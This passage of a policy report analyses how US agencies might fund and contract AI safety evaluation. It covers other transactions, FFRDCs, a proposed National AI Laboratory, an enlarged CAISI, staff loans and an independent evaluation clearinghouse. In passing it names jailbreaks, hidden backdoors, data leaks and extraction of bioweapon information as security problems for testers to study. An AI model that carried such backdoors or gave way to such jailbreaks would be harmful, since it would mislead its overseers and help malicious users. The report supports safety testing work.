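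The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) does not mention OTs either, but it would keep the centre in NIST, so the existing power should cover it. It would also create a process for voluntary agreements, including agreements for classified tests, with organisations that develop or evaluate advanced systems. That could help a nonprofit gain access, though the draft does not say that the centre would pay. The commerce secretary could study whether to move the centre out of NIST and what further authority it should have. If the centre moves, that would be a good time to ask for an express OT power.

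The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which has sponsors from both parties, would add the centre to NIST's founding act. NIST's OT power exists to further the purposes of that act, so this is the closest legal fit.

### Safety organisations and the Humane Intelligence pilot

It is difficult to find out how many safety organisations hold OTs. OTs with developers are easy to find because the Pentagon announces large awards, but a nonprofit might hold a small one that attracted no notice, or work under another organisation's. Many defence OTs go through consortia, groups of companies and universities that receive projects under one umbrella agreement, so the award may not name the organisation doing the work.

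In 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to set up procedures for identifying who performs individual OT projects, and in December 2024 it ordered a process for tracking awards to small businesses and nontraditional contractors, including awards made through consortia. The later instruction does not single out nonprofits, so the new figures may miss any that do not also count as nontraditional contractors. The lack of well-known examples is therefore weak evidence that OT awards to nonprofits are rare, and no evidence that a nonprofit could not get one.

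The public may learn little about which instrument the Pentagon uses, even for its best-known work with a nonprofit AI tester. That work was a pilot with Humane Intelligence, which organises red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make an AI system fail. In the pilot, which the Pentagon announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on two military medical tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They recorded more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. It is unclear whether the Pentagon used an OT, an ordinary contract, a subcontract or something else.

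The pilot would have been a plausible candidate for a prototype OT. It tested commercial technology for a defence purpose, and a nonprofit did a significant part of the work, although lawyers might have argued about whether Humane Intelligence counted as a research institution. A competitively awarded OT could have led to a follow-on agreement to test medical chatbots across the armed forces. Other nonprofits would benefit from knowing which instrument the Pentagon chose, since they could ask for the same one.

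### Who gains from negotiation

The main objection to OTs is that negotiable terms favour whoever has the better lawyers. If a proper review of an agreement takes 40 hours at $600 an hour, it costs $24,000, which is 8% of a $300,000 award but only 0.012% of a $200 million one. A developer can also refuse to sign, since it has other customers and the agency wants its model. A nonprofit that needs the award to pay next year's salaries is much less able to refuse.

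The government may also have the better lawyers. Wagner warns that the energy department can use an OT's flexibility to claim broad rights to use new inventions and to insist on manufacturing in the United States, and advises applicants to weigh the drawbacks of the terms carefully. NIST's authority covers terms that NIST finds appropriate, so a partner can influence them only if it is prepared to leave the negotiation.

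Standard clauses protect people who forget to ask for a right, for example by letting most contractors and grant recipients publish. Under the energy department's sample agreement, only the terms in the agreement and those the law requires for OTs apply. A nonprofit that signed an OT without a publication clause might have nothing to rely on if the agency objected to a paper. Auditors and losing bidders also have weaker rights than under an ordinary contract.

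Supporters reasonably reply that standard contracts also favour organisations with a contracts department. An OT may be only 30 pages long and can use ordinary language. But this advantage is shrinking. Agencies can now buy many tests as commercial services at a fixed price, without special accounting. Nextgov reports that the 2026 defence act also raised the thresholds at which contractors must meet the Cost Accounting Standards and supply certified pricing data. For a small nonprofit selling a simple test, an OT may offer little that a purchase order does not. It is more useful when the nonprofit brings valuable secrets of its own, or when the agency may want to expand a pilot quickly.

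An agency could reduce the imbalance by publishing a short set of default terms for safety testers, as the energy department has done with its appendices. The defaults might let the nonprofit keep its test questions, publish after a fixed review period, and receive part of the money at the start. Large developers would still negotiate their own agreements, but a five-person group could sign the default one after a day with a lawyer. Until an agency does this, a nonprofit that receives a draft OT should compare it with the contract or grant it might otherwise have received, and ask for any protections the draft lacks.

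## The case for a dedicated research centre

A contract, a grant or an OT usually pays for one project, and when the money runs out the team has to find other work. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is operated by an outside organisation for a sponsoring agency. It keeps the team together for years, and its staff can see information that ordinary contractors cannot. American agencies have used FFRDCs since the Second World War. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, is probably the most famous. NASA sets the strategic goals, and the laboratory builds spacecraft to meet them, such as the Perseverance rover.

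The argument for an AI centre usually starts with pay. Researchers at an FFRDC work for its operator, so civil-service pay scales do not apply to them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, has proposed an FFRDC at the Commerce Department. Its plan, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap.

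However, an operator can pay more than the government only if its budget allows. The plan uses the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University, as a yardstick for size. SEI has about 700 staff and $130 million a year, or roughly $186,000 a head, which has to cover buildings, computers and administration as well as salaries. A centre with that budget might outbid the civil service for some people but could not match what the companies pay. The plan's better argument is that many leading industry researchers have been looking for university posts at drastically lower salaries because they want more freedom in their research. A centre that let them publish might attract some.

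Long-term support matters most for questions that take a long time to answer. A tester can find out in a few weeks whether a new model writes working malware, but it takes years to learn whether a good score on this year's test predicts safe behaviour in hospitals, because someone has to track the same models once they are in use and compare the results. A nonprofit with a single order, like SecureBio's from NIST, could hardly hire anyone for that work.

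The third attraction is access. Suppose the government wants to know whether an AI agent could break into a payroll system that a contractor built. A realistic test needs the contractor's design documents, a copy of the system and officials who can explain how they use it. An FFRDC may have all of these. But researchers at some Defense Department centres had to negotiate separately with each company whose data they needed. The department ran a pilot to spare them this, and GAO concluded in 2020 that the pilot needed better oversight and evaluation.

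Finally, an FFRDC is not allowed to have organisational conflicts of interest. An agency that hires an ordinary evaluator has to manage such conflicts case by case, but it can require from the start that an FFRDC take no money from developers.

### The rules now in force

Two versions of FAR Part 35, which contains the rules for FFRDCs, are in circulation. The Federation of American Scientists used the older one, which required an agency to publish at least three notices over 90 days before sponsoring a new centre. The overhauled version requires only one notice, posted on the government's contracting website at least 90 days before the agency issues the contract.

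The overhauled text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) now applies. Bradley (2025), in *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06*, ordered contracting officers at the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to follow it from 15 January 2026. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* did the same for the Pentagon from 1 February. Both orders last until the departments rescind them or the FAR is formally amended to include the new text. The amendment process has begun, but Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* notes that comments on September's formal proposal closed on 19 October and that the proposal gave no date for a final rule.

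The change saves paperwork more than time, since an agency has to wait about three months under either version. Congress could remove that delay by passing a law that requires the agency to create the centre, because the agency would then not need to give notice.

Under the *FAR Overhaul*, a centre has special access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary information, and to government employees and facilities. In exchange, it must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. This duty does not extend to the public. The FFRDC rules also do not give the centre's researchers a right to publish, so an operator that wants to recruit people by promising open research should write that promise into the contract.

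The sponsor and the centre must sign a sponsoring agreement, which can last up to five years. They can renew it for up to five years at a time. It has to state the centre's purpose, whether the centre may work for anyone besides the sponsor, what happens to any financial reserves, and who owns the buildings and equipment if the relationship ends. The agreement can be part of the centre's operating contract, as it is at Fermilab, the Energy Department's particle physics laboratory near Chicago. Fermilab's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center Sponsoring Agreement* (2010) is a contract clause of four short paragraphs. It grants the special access, imposes the duties that go with it, allows outside work under the department's rules, and forbids the contractor to exploit its position against private competitors.

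The general rules now make that last ban firmer. The codified version, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, stated only that it was "not the Government's intent" for a centre to use its privileged access to compete with the private sector. The overhauled text prohibits it. A separate ban, which must appear in every sponsoring agreement or in the sponsor's own policies, stops a centre from competing with other organisations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. The centre's parent organisation can still bid with its other staff. As a further exception, the Department of War's rules let three centres that work mainly as research laboratories, including SEI, answer certain calls for research proposals.

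An agency that wants to found a centre must first verify that existing sources cannot effectively meet its need. It must have enough expertise of its own to judge the centre's work and keep its support reasonably steady, and the head of the agency must approve the centre. The defence and homeland security departments and NASA also cannot spend defence appropriations on running a new centre until 60 days after Congress has received a report on it, a restriction that does not apply to the Commerce Department.

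Before each renewal, the sponsor has to review whether it still needs the centre and whether someone else could do the work. It must also assess how well the centre has kept its objectivity, technical expertise and ability to respond quickly, and whether its managers control costs. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to renew. If the sponsor withdraws, another agency can take the centre over. If none does, the government must wind it down.

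### A National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to apply this approach to AI within two years. Its proposed National AI Laboratory would develop ways to measure and compare AI models so that the results predict performance on real tasks. It would look for security problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hidden backdoors, leaks of sensitive data, and attacks that extract information about biological weapons. It would also help write international standards and advise on which models or chips might need export controls.

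Much of this work needs no classified information, but some staff would need security clearances, for example to check whether a model could leak a particular secret. The laboratory would mix long research projects with regular tests of new models, and it would keep some people free to respond to emergencies. A nonprofit on a fixed-price order would struggle to provide emergency response because nobody pays it to keep staff on standby.

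The plan describes two possible sizes for the centre. The smaller would have dozens of researchers and support staff and might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, on the scale of the department's one existing FFRDC, which works on cybersecurity. It could not cover every task, but it could start sooner and test whether the idea works. The larger would be more like SEI. Computing would cost millions of dollars a year, but much less than training a leading model from scratch, because the centre would mostly experiment on models that others had trained.

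Even the small version might cost twice CAISSI's 2026 funding, and a laboratory with SEI's budget might cost almost nine times that funding. None of this year's draft bills on CAISSI would authorise enough to cover the full laboratory.

Supervision may be the harder problem. The department has to show it has the expertise to judge the laboratory's work, and the plan relies on CAISSI for this, which may struggle after this year's upheavals. If CAISSI's best remaining scientists moved to the laboratory for better pay and the same mission, the government would have fewer people who could tell whether the laboratory's tests were any good. The plan treats the two as complements and suggests staff exchanges, but these would help only if CAISSI had staff to spare. A sensible department would probably strengthen CAISSI before setting up the laboratory, or at least at the same time.

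The plan also gives too little support for its claim that existing sources cannot do the job. It argues, fairly, that SEI concentrates on defence and that some of the energy department's laboratories mainly use AI to speed up science. It acknowledges that universities and companies do some of the relevant work but considers this too patchy for the department's needs. The groups that won NIST's chemical and biological competition, or bid for Britain's cyber research, could argue that the government lacks a budget rather than a supplier. The plan's best answer is that none of them combines all three of secure access, permanent staff and freedom from commercial interests.

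### How long it takes to found one

Two precedents suggest roughly how long a new centre takes to set up. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC took 17 months to go from a first notice, on 22 April 2013, to a contract award, on 24 September 2014. MITRE, a large nonprofit that runs several such centres, won the contract to operate it. The Department of Homeland Security published its notice for a systems engineering centre on 3 April 2008 and chose MITRE to run it in 2009. The plan estimates 12 to 18 months from notice to full operation.

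That estimate looks optimistic, because after 17 months MITRE had only a contract and still had to start the work. If the Commerce Department published a notice in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would have an operator in about June 2028. The operator would then have to hire researchers, some of whom might wait months for clearances. NIST could run its sixteen-week competition for chemical and biological tests four times in the 17 months it would take to sign the new centre's contract.

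The new notice rule will not shorten the 17 months much, because the compulsory 90 days made up only about three of them. The rest presumably went on planning, choosing an operator and negotiating terms. Funding could also delay a new centre, since the department needs Congress to fund it every year.

Supporters can reply that the delay occurs only once. After that, the sponsor can give the centre new work without finding a new supplier each time. This is a strong argument if the government expects to test AI models for decades, but it offers little to an agency that has to decide about a model next month.

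### Using a centre that already exists

An agency can avoid most of the wait by using an existing research centre. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes this for national-security testing. She objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps set a classified threshold for AI models' cyber capabilities and decides which models cross it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

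She wants the Defense Department to designate some of its existing FFRDCs as independent assessors. Her candidates are SEI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and know the agencies involved. They would examine the evidence, but cleared officials would make the final decision. FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, divides the work in a similar way.

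The proposal is practical because these centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, so the department would not have to set up a new organisation. Liu admits that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers both manageable for that reason. Time could still be a problem. According to a summary by the think tank IAPS, the framework gives the government access to a model for at most 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners.

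Her claim about independence is weaker. The centres do not depend on developers' money, so they have no financial reason to clear a model or to flag it. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes NSA. NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, which makes that centre an odd choice to check NSA's judgement. A friendly insider may be good enough to catch technical errors, but an assessor that had to tell NSA its whole threshold was wrong would be safer with a different sponsor.

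The Pentagon cannot fund one of its federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) if a member of the centre's board also sits on the board of a company with a defence contract, unless the department has approved the centre's conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both received defence awards, so anyone who sat on the boards of both an FFRDC and either company could put the centre's funding at risk.

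The Pentagon also has long-term arrangements with university affiliated research centers, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Universities always run these centers, which follow Defense Department policy rather than the FAR's rules for FFRDCs and usually have more freedom to compete for other work.

In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two AI centres with MITRE, one to improve manufacturing productivity and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. That is more than CAISI's total funding for 2026. It is unclear whether MITRE does the work through the cybersecurity FFRDC or under a separate agreement, and neither centre exists mainly to test AI models for safety. Still, the $20 million for MITRE, which NIST has worked with since 2014, is far above the ceiling that NIST's five chemical and biological testers share.

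The Commerce Department could in theory extend the cybersecurity FFRDC to cover AI evaluation instead of founding a new laboratory. If this changed the centre's basic mission, the department would have to meet the same requirements as for a new centre, including the public notice. It would at least already have an operator, MITRE, but MITRE would gain a large new field of work that specialist safety organisations might have wanted to compete for.

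### What a safety organisation could gain or lose

A safety organisation's most ambitious option would be to operate the centre itself. The rules allow nonprofit operators, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions nonprofits devoted to AI measurement as possible candidates. A ten-person group would have to grow several times over to run even the small version. It would also need secure premises and, since agencies generally reimburse operators for their costs, a full cost-accounting system. A partnership with a university might be more realistic.

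The operator would also need to check its other income for conflicts of interest. The parent organisation is exempt from the ban on competing for federal contracts, but the rules contain no similar exemption from the ban on conflicts of interest. An evaluator that sells tests to developers might have to stop selling them, or put the centre in a separate unit and persuade the sponsor that the separation was real. If it stopped, it would lose those customers in exchange for an agreement that the government might not renew after five years.

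A subcontract is easier to manage. The operator would handle the accounting, the security and most of the dealings with the agency, and the nonprofit would supply what it does best, such as questions that test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses. The nonprofit could probably keep its other customers, though the operator would have to check for conflicts of interest. The risk is that the nonprofit would depend on the operator, which decides how much work to pass on and may hire its own virologists.

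The third possibility is that the nonprofit loses work to the centre. NIST does not have to place another order with SecureBio, and if it had its own laboratory, it might give the next set of biological tests to that laboratory. The ban on competing would not help SecureBio, because the laboratory would receive the work as an assignment from its sponsor, without bidding against anyone. Agencies other than NIST may use the centre only for work that the private sector does not offer, and they have to document this.

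The centre could take staff as well as projects from outside organisations. If it hired three researchers from a ten-person nonprofit by offering higher pay and five years of steady funding, the nonprofit might close. The country would have the same experts, but fewer independent organisations from which they could disagree with one another.

Safety organisations could try to influence the outcome during the 90-day notice period, when the sponsor must invite comments. A group could describe the tests it already provides and ask the agency to leave them outside the centre's mission. The request would have a basis in the rules, which require the sponsor to define the mission clearly enough to separate the centre's work from that of other organisations. But because there is only one notice, a small group could easily miss it.

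### Criticisms and audits

Critics have long complained that FFRDCs drift beyond their original missions and that sponsors renew them without seriously considering alternatives. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges both complaints. A centre that has finished its original task still has hundreds of employees who need work, and the sponsor finds it easier to give that work to people it knows than to run a competition.

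GAO's audit evidence is older and more mixed. In 2008 it reviewed eight centres sponsored by four departments. Three of the departments generally held full competitions to choose operators, but the Defense Department consistently awarded its contracts without competition, which the law allows with proper justification. GAO also found that the health and homeland security departments had conflict-of-interest policies too vague to ensure that operators dealt with their employees' personal conflicts. The departments supervised their centres differently and had no formal means of learning from one another. These findings show that the quality of oversight depended heavily on the sponsor, though they don't show that the centres did poor work. That dependence is a concern for a department whose only FFRDC is one of the smallest in the government.

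Sponsors can reply that they do replace operators. The Energy Department put the Fermilab contract out to competition, and a new company, Fermi Forward Discovery Group, took over in January 2025. The University of Chicago was part of both the old and new operators, though, so the change was only partial. The overhauled rules still require sponsors to review alternatives before every renewal, but not to publish the review. A sponsor could respond to critics by publishing at least a summary.

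Too much supervision also causes trouble. The Energy Department adopted closer oversight of its centres after concerns about how it managed them, and people then complained of micromanagement and lost flexibility. A panel of experts consulted by the Institute for Defense Analyses thought the best sponsors set the research objectives and let the laboratories choose the projects and methods. For an AI laboratory, the Commerce Department might ask whether current models can help a novice culture a virus and let the scientists decide how to find out. That requires officials who understand the subject well enough to leave the scientists alone, so it again depends on the strength of CAISSI.

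Dependence on one sponsor is harder to fix because the rules are designed to create it. A centre that cannot compete for most federal contracts has little reason to flatter other customers, but it also has few alternatives if its sponsor turns hostile. The proposed laboratory would be in a particularly awkward position because its sponsor would want it to promote American AI abroad while looking for dangerous flaws in American models. The conflict-of-interest rule would not address this problem, since it covers only the operator's interests.

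More than one agency can sponsor a centre, as long as one of them takes the lead. If the Energy Department paid part of the laboratory's costs, the Commerce Department could not so easily deprive the laboratory of money after an unwelcome result. The sponsoring agreement could also let the laboratory accept work from state governments or charities. But joint sponsors would have to agree on priorities, and the negotiations might add to the 17 months.

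## The case for in-house capacity and independent funding bodies

Some reformers would hire the experts into government so that agencies could test models without relying on an outside research centre or nonprofit. Others would keep the testers outside government but put an independent body between them and their funders. Either approach would reduce, but not eliminate, the contracts agencies sign directly with safety organisations.

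### A much larger government centre

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISSI into what it calls CAISI+, after the centre's earlier name. Setting it up would cost $155 million to $275 million, and running it would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, about four to ten times the centre's 2026 funding. It would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. Roughly half of all its employees would do technical research, and another quarter to a third would work on security, including attacking models to learn what a malicious user could do with them.

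Part of the setup money would pay for a secure computing site. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that define a trained system, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to steal them. CAISI+ would keep them on machines cut off from outside networks and built to resist attacks by states. The centre might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than a developer uses for training, and could run less sensitive tests at the energy department's laboratories. Without a secure site, it could not safely host the weights, which would severely limit its testing.

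This is probably the best argument for doing the work inside government. A ten-person nonprofit could not build a site like that, and a developer might lend the government a model it would refuse to lend the nonprofit. The director of CAISI+ would also be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could send warnings straight to the National Security Council, a role no contractor could fill. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the plan, adds an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act for sensitive commercial information. Developers would then get some of the secrecy of a CRADA without negotiating one.

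The plan aimed for full capacity by early 2027. That date is now weeks away, and the centre is still nowhere near that size.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that it would cost $84 million a year for the centre to do every task the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives it. A limited version, at $26 million, could run basic tests and write baseline standards but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 is close to the limited version. IFP argues that the government was largely unprepared when developers released models in 2026 that could carry out large cyberattacks on their own. It compares the full budget to the price of one F-35 fighter.

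IFP suggests that if Congress does not provide the money, NIST could move some from its roughly $1.1 billion research account, about 70% of which is flexible. Other agencies could also pay the centre to test models for them. Both routes need only the executive branch's agreement, but NIST's other laboratories would presumably object to the transfer.

### The work that would stay outside

Neither plan would end outside work. IFP's plan sets aside 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, or roughly $7 million a year in the $84 million version. That annual sum is more than twice the most that NIST's five chemical and biological testers can receive between them over five years. A safety organisation could therefore earn more from a large government centre than from the present small one.

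The kind of work would change, however. IFP proposes few staff for research on hidden backdoors, because outsiders can do much of it, and few for general capability tests, which companies already do well. It expects the centre to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with other agencies that have the expertise. A nonprofit that specialises in biological tests might lose business to those agencies, while a university group that studies backdoors might gain some. CAISI+ would also fund research on keeping AI systems under human control, and would need to use grants or contracts to do so, like any other agency.

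The NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* takes a similar middle position. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, favours more federal support for independent auditors, with the government's own testers stepping in if the auditors' work is inadequate. That seems sensible, because an agency with no experts cannot tell a good outside test from a bad one. NTIA does not say which the government should fund first, and the centre can hardly afford both on its present budget.

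### The bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest of this year's bills to put the centre into law. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none in June 2026, after adding work on standards for AI agents and on AI that does AI research. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the authorised $20 million a year "insufficient" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer gives another reason, a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a limit set by the House's spending committee.

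The text that went to the committee would give the centre a legal basis but no power to regulate. The centre could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer. The director could publish the centre's own evaluations but would not have to. The section would expire after five years, so an outside partner could not count on the centre indefinitely.

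The Great American AI Act, a broader draft, would have the centre supervise private testers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain an "independent verification organization", licensed by the centre, to audit whether they met the act's transparency rules. A licensed safety organisation could then support itself with income from developers, without any government contract. But Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations, and a provision overriding state AI laws all but ended the draft's chances of passing this year. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would set up places to test AI with the national laboratories, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026).

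None of the three appears to have passed either chamber. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters of these three will probably have to start again in January, when Democrats take over the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The unanimous committee vote suggests that the narrower bill could return.

### Federal pay

Both plans depend on hiring people developers also want. IFP assumes an average salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and a total cost of about $350,000 for each technical employee. It expects that the centre would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than that scale allows in order to compete with industry.

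Supporters reply that the government has exceptions to the ordinary pay scale. CAISI+ would use special pay grades for senior scientists, retention bonuses and faster hiring. The House bill would let the commerce secretary pay some experts as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000, but it allows only 15 such appointments. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit on appointments, then withdrew it.

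Some people accept the lower pay. Transformer describes the centre's staff as among the strongest technical experts in Washington. As of July they included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. This shows that the government can attract a few leading researchers, but CAISI+ would need to recruit and keep dozens.

### Borrowing an employee from a nonprofit

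An agency can also borrow an expert under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits lend their employees to federal agencies. The agency, the employer and the employee sign an agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by up to two more. The employee must have worked for that employer in a permanent job for at least 90 days.

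Suppose a biosecurity nonprofit lends the centre a biologist who earns $150,000 a year. She can take a temporary federal appointment or stay on the nonprofit's payroll. If she stays, she keeps her salary even if a federal employee in the same job would earn less. The two sides negotiate whether the agency reimburses all, some or none of her pay and benefits. An 18-month loan without reimbursement would cost the nonprofit $225,000 in salary alone. The agency could accept such a loan without breaking the ban on voluntary services because the Act authorises it.

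A nonprofit employee on loan to the centre has to follow most of the ethics rules that apply to federal employees, including the criminal law on conflicts of interest. Without a waiver, she could not help decide whether the centre should place another order with her nonprofit, because the decision would affect its finances. She also could not represent the nonprofit in its dealings with the government. She would have to follow the limits on federal employees' political activity, and she could face prosecution for revealing a developer's trade secrets.

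When the loan ends, she can return to her old job and owes the government no further service. But she may never represent the nonprofit before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that she worked on substantially as an official. A two-year ban covers specific matters she was responsible for in her last year in government, even if she did not work on them herself. These bans apply mainly to communications meant to influence officials, so she can usually still work on these matters behind the scenes. She can also write new biology questions or publish her own research, as long as she does not use confidential information from her time at the centre.

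A nonprofit safety organisation can lend staff to an agency only if one of its main functions is to provide research, advice or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management, and the agency has to certify that it meets this condition. A company such as Scale AI does not qualify. A ten-person nonprofit that qualifies might still be unable to spare its only biologist for a year and a half.

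IFP regards these loans as a stopgap that could not staff even its $26 million version of the centre. They may be more useful for sharing knowledge, since the biologist would return knowing how officials choose their tests, and her temporary colleagues would know how to write better tests. The House bill would require an annual report that includes any recommendations for filling gaps in the centre's staff with such rotations.

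### Political control

A bigger budget would not give the centre more influence. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's newest models days before the government's export controls took the model offline, but the results appear to have had little effect on the decision. The White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the centre's testing agreements without explanation.

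Supporters of in-house testing can point to Britain. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's published documents on their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that its American counterpart found. UK AISI has far more money and closer ties to the rest of its government, either of which could explain the difference. It has also spent millions of pounds on outside researchers, so its record does not show that a government can manage without them.

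Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, which might help with recruitment, but would not necessarily protect the director. The House text has the commerce secretary appoint the director but sets no fixed term or limits on dismissal, so it would not have protected Burns.

The research institute Data & Society argues in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) that protecting people requires checks at many points between an AI system's development and its use, and that testing a few advanced models in a laboratory covers only one. For example, a hospital could still misuse a model that had passed every government test.

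### A clearinghouse for evaluations

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less able to act as neutral technical judges. It therefore proposes that accredited private auditors do the testing under a federal clearinghouse created by Congress.

At present, developers test their own models or choose the outside firm that does. Under the plan, a developer that opted in would pay a fee to the clearinghouse, which would use the fees to fund auditors and would assign one to each job. An auditor could then report a serious flaw without worrying that the developer would hire someone more lenient next time. This could give a safety organisation steady income without a government contract or a developer as its client.

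To receive assignments, an auditor would have to pass a formal accreditation process with minimum standards. These might resemble the standards in an earlier design, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), which would require assessors to have strong internal security and a record of finding faults in AI systems. It would also rotate assessors after a set period so that none grew too close to one company. Requiring a track record could shut out new groups, which the Federation of American Scientists wants the funding to support, so the clearinghouse would need some way to admit them on trial.

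Koivula and Tlaie propose a private fund run by an independent nonprofit. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, the kind of organisation that might receive money from it. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Four contributions at the low end would total $40 million, well over twice CAISI's 2026 budget. A private fund could start without an act of Congress, but a federal clearinghouse would probably need one, because agencies generally have to hand the money they receive to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it.

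The voluntary fee is the weakest part of the federal plan because a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. Supporters can reply that new laws in Europe and several American states are making evaluation a normal part of governing AI, so developers will want results that others trust. That might persuade companies with good safety records to join, but probably not the ones that most need testing.

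Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also relies on voluntary participation but favours a competitive market of licensed evaluators. Competition might keep prices down and encourage better methods. It could also reward the most lenient evaluators, which is why the clearinghouse would not let developers choose their own.

A clearinghouse would also cost money. If it spent 10% of a $40 million fund on administration, that $4 million could have paid about 27 researchers $150,000 each instead. It could also make the spending harder to follow, as happened in Britain when a small company ran UK AISI's evaluation fund. Supporters can fairly answer that every developer, agency and evaluator now negotiates its own agreements, and that a single set of terms could save much of that work. Outsiders could check whether it saved that work only if the clearinghouse published its assignments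 and payments.

### Who governs the intermediary

The nearest precedent is in financial auditing. After accounting scandals such as Enron's, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and is funded mainly by fees from those companies. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* records suggestions for a similar board to oversee AI auditors. The clearinghouse would go further than the financial model, in which listed companies still choose their own auditors.

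The board's funding has not protected it from politics. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA monitoring proposed changes to public company auditing oversight* reported that a House committee drafted a measure to defund the board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In May 2026 the board was still writing rules while facing questions from a senator who has long criticised it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*. An AI clearinghouse under federal oversight could face similar treatment. Its supporters' best reply is that private auditors would write the findings, so an administration that disliked a result would have to pressure several organisations instead of one office.

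Industry could also gain too much influence. The Trump administration has considered an independent regulator, similar to Finra, that would vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Finra is the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Under any design, developers would fund the regulator and know the technology better than most of its board members. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a New York City law requiring audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

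### A foundation for NIST

A more modest proposal would create a nonprofit to raise private money for NIST. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025), known as the EPIC Act, would direct NIST to establish a Foundation for Standards and Metrology. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons, Congress has already authorised similar foundations for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agriculture and energy departments.

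A charity that wanted better tests for AI-assisted hacking could give the foundation $2 million, and the foundation could pay for a group of research fellows or a joint project with NIST. A nonprofit foundation does not normally have to follow the FAR, so it might be able to pay a small evaluator more quickly than NIST could. Of the two plans for a larger centre, IFP's would use the foundation for fellowships and partnerships, while CAISI+ might seek money from it if Congress provided too little funding.

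The bill has broad support but has made little progress in Congress. The House Science Committee passed an earlier version by voice vote in June 2024 (Brazille, 2024), and four former NIST directors backed it, but it never became law. Members of both parties reintroduced the bill in April 2025, according to FedScoop. AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the House bill after that.

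Developers, as well as charities, could give to the foundation, and might then pay for fellows at the centre that tests their models. In a similar case, NIH stopped a large trial of moderate drinking in 2018 after an inquiry found that its staff had sought funding from alcohol companies, which were paying for the trial through the NIH foundation. Supporters of a NIST foundation can answer that Congress would still pay for the centre's core work, as IFP proposes, so donors would fund only the extras. The foundation could also refuse developers' money for anything connected with testing, and publish the name of every donor and the project each gift supports.

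## Whether the instrument leaves room for national-security work

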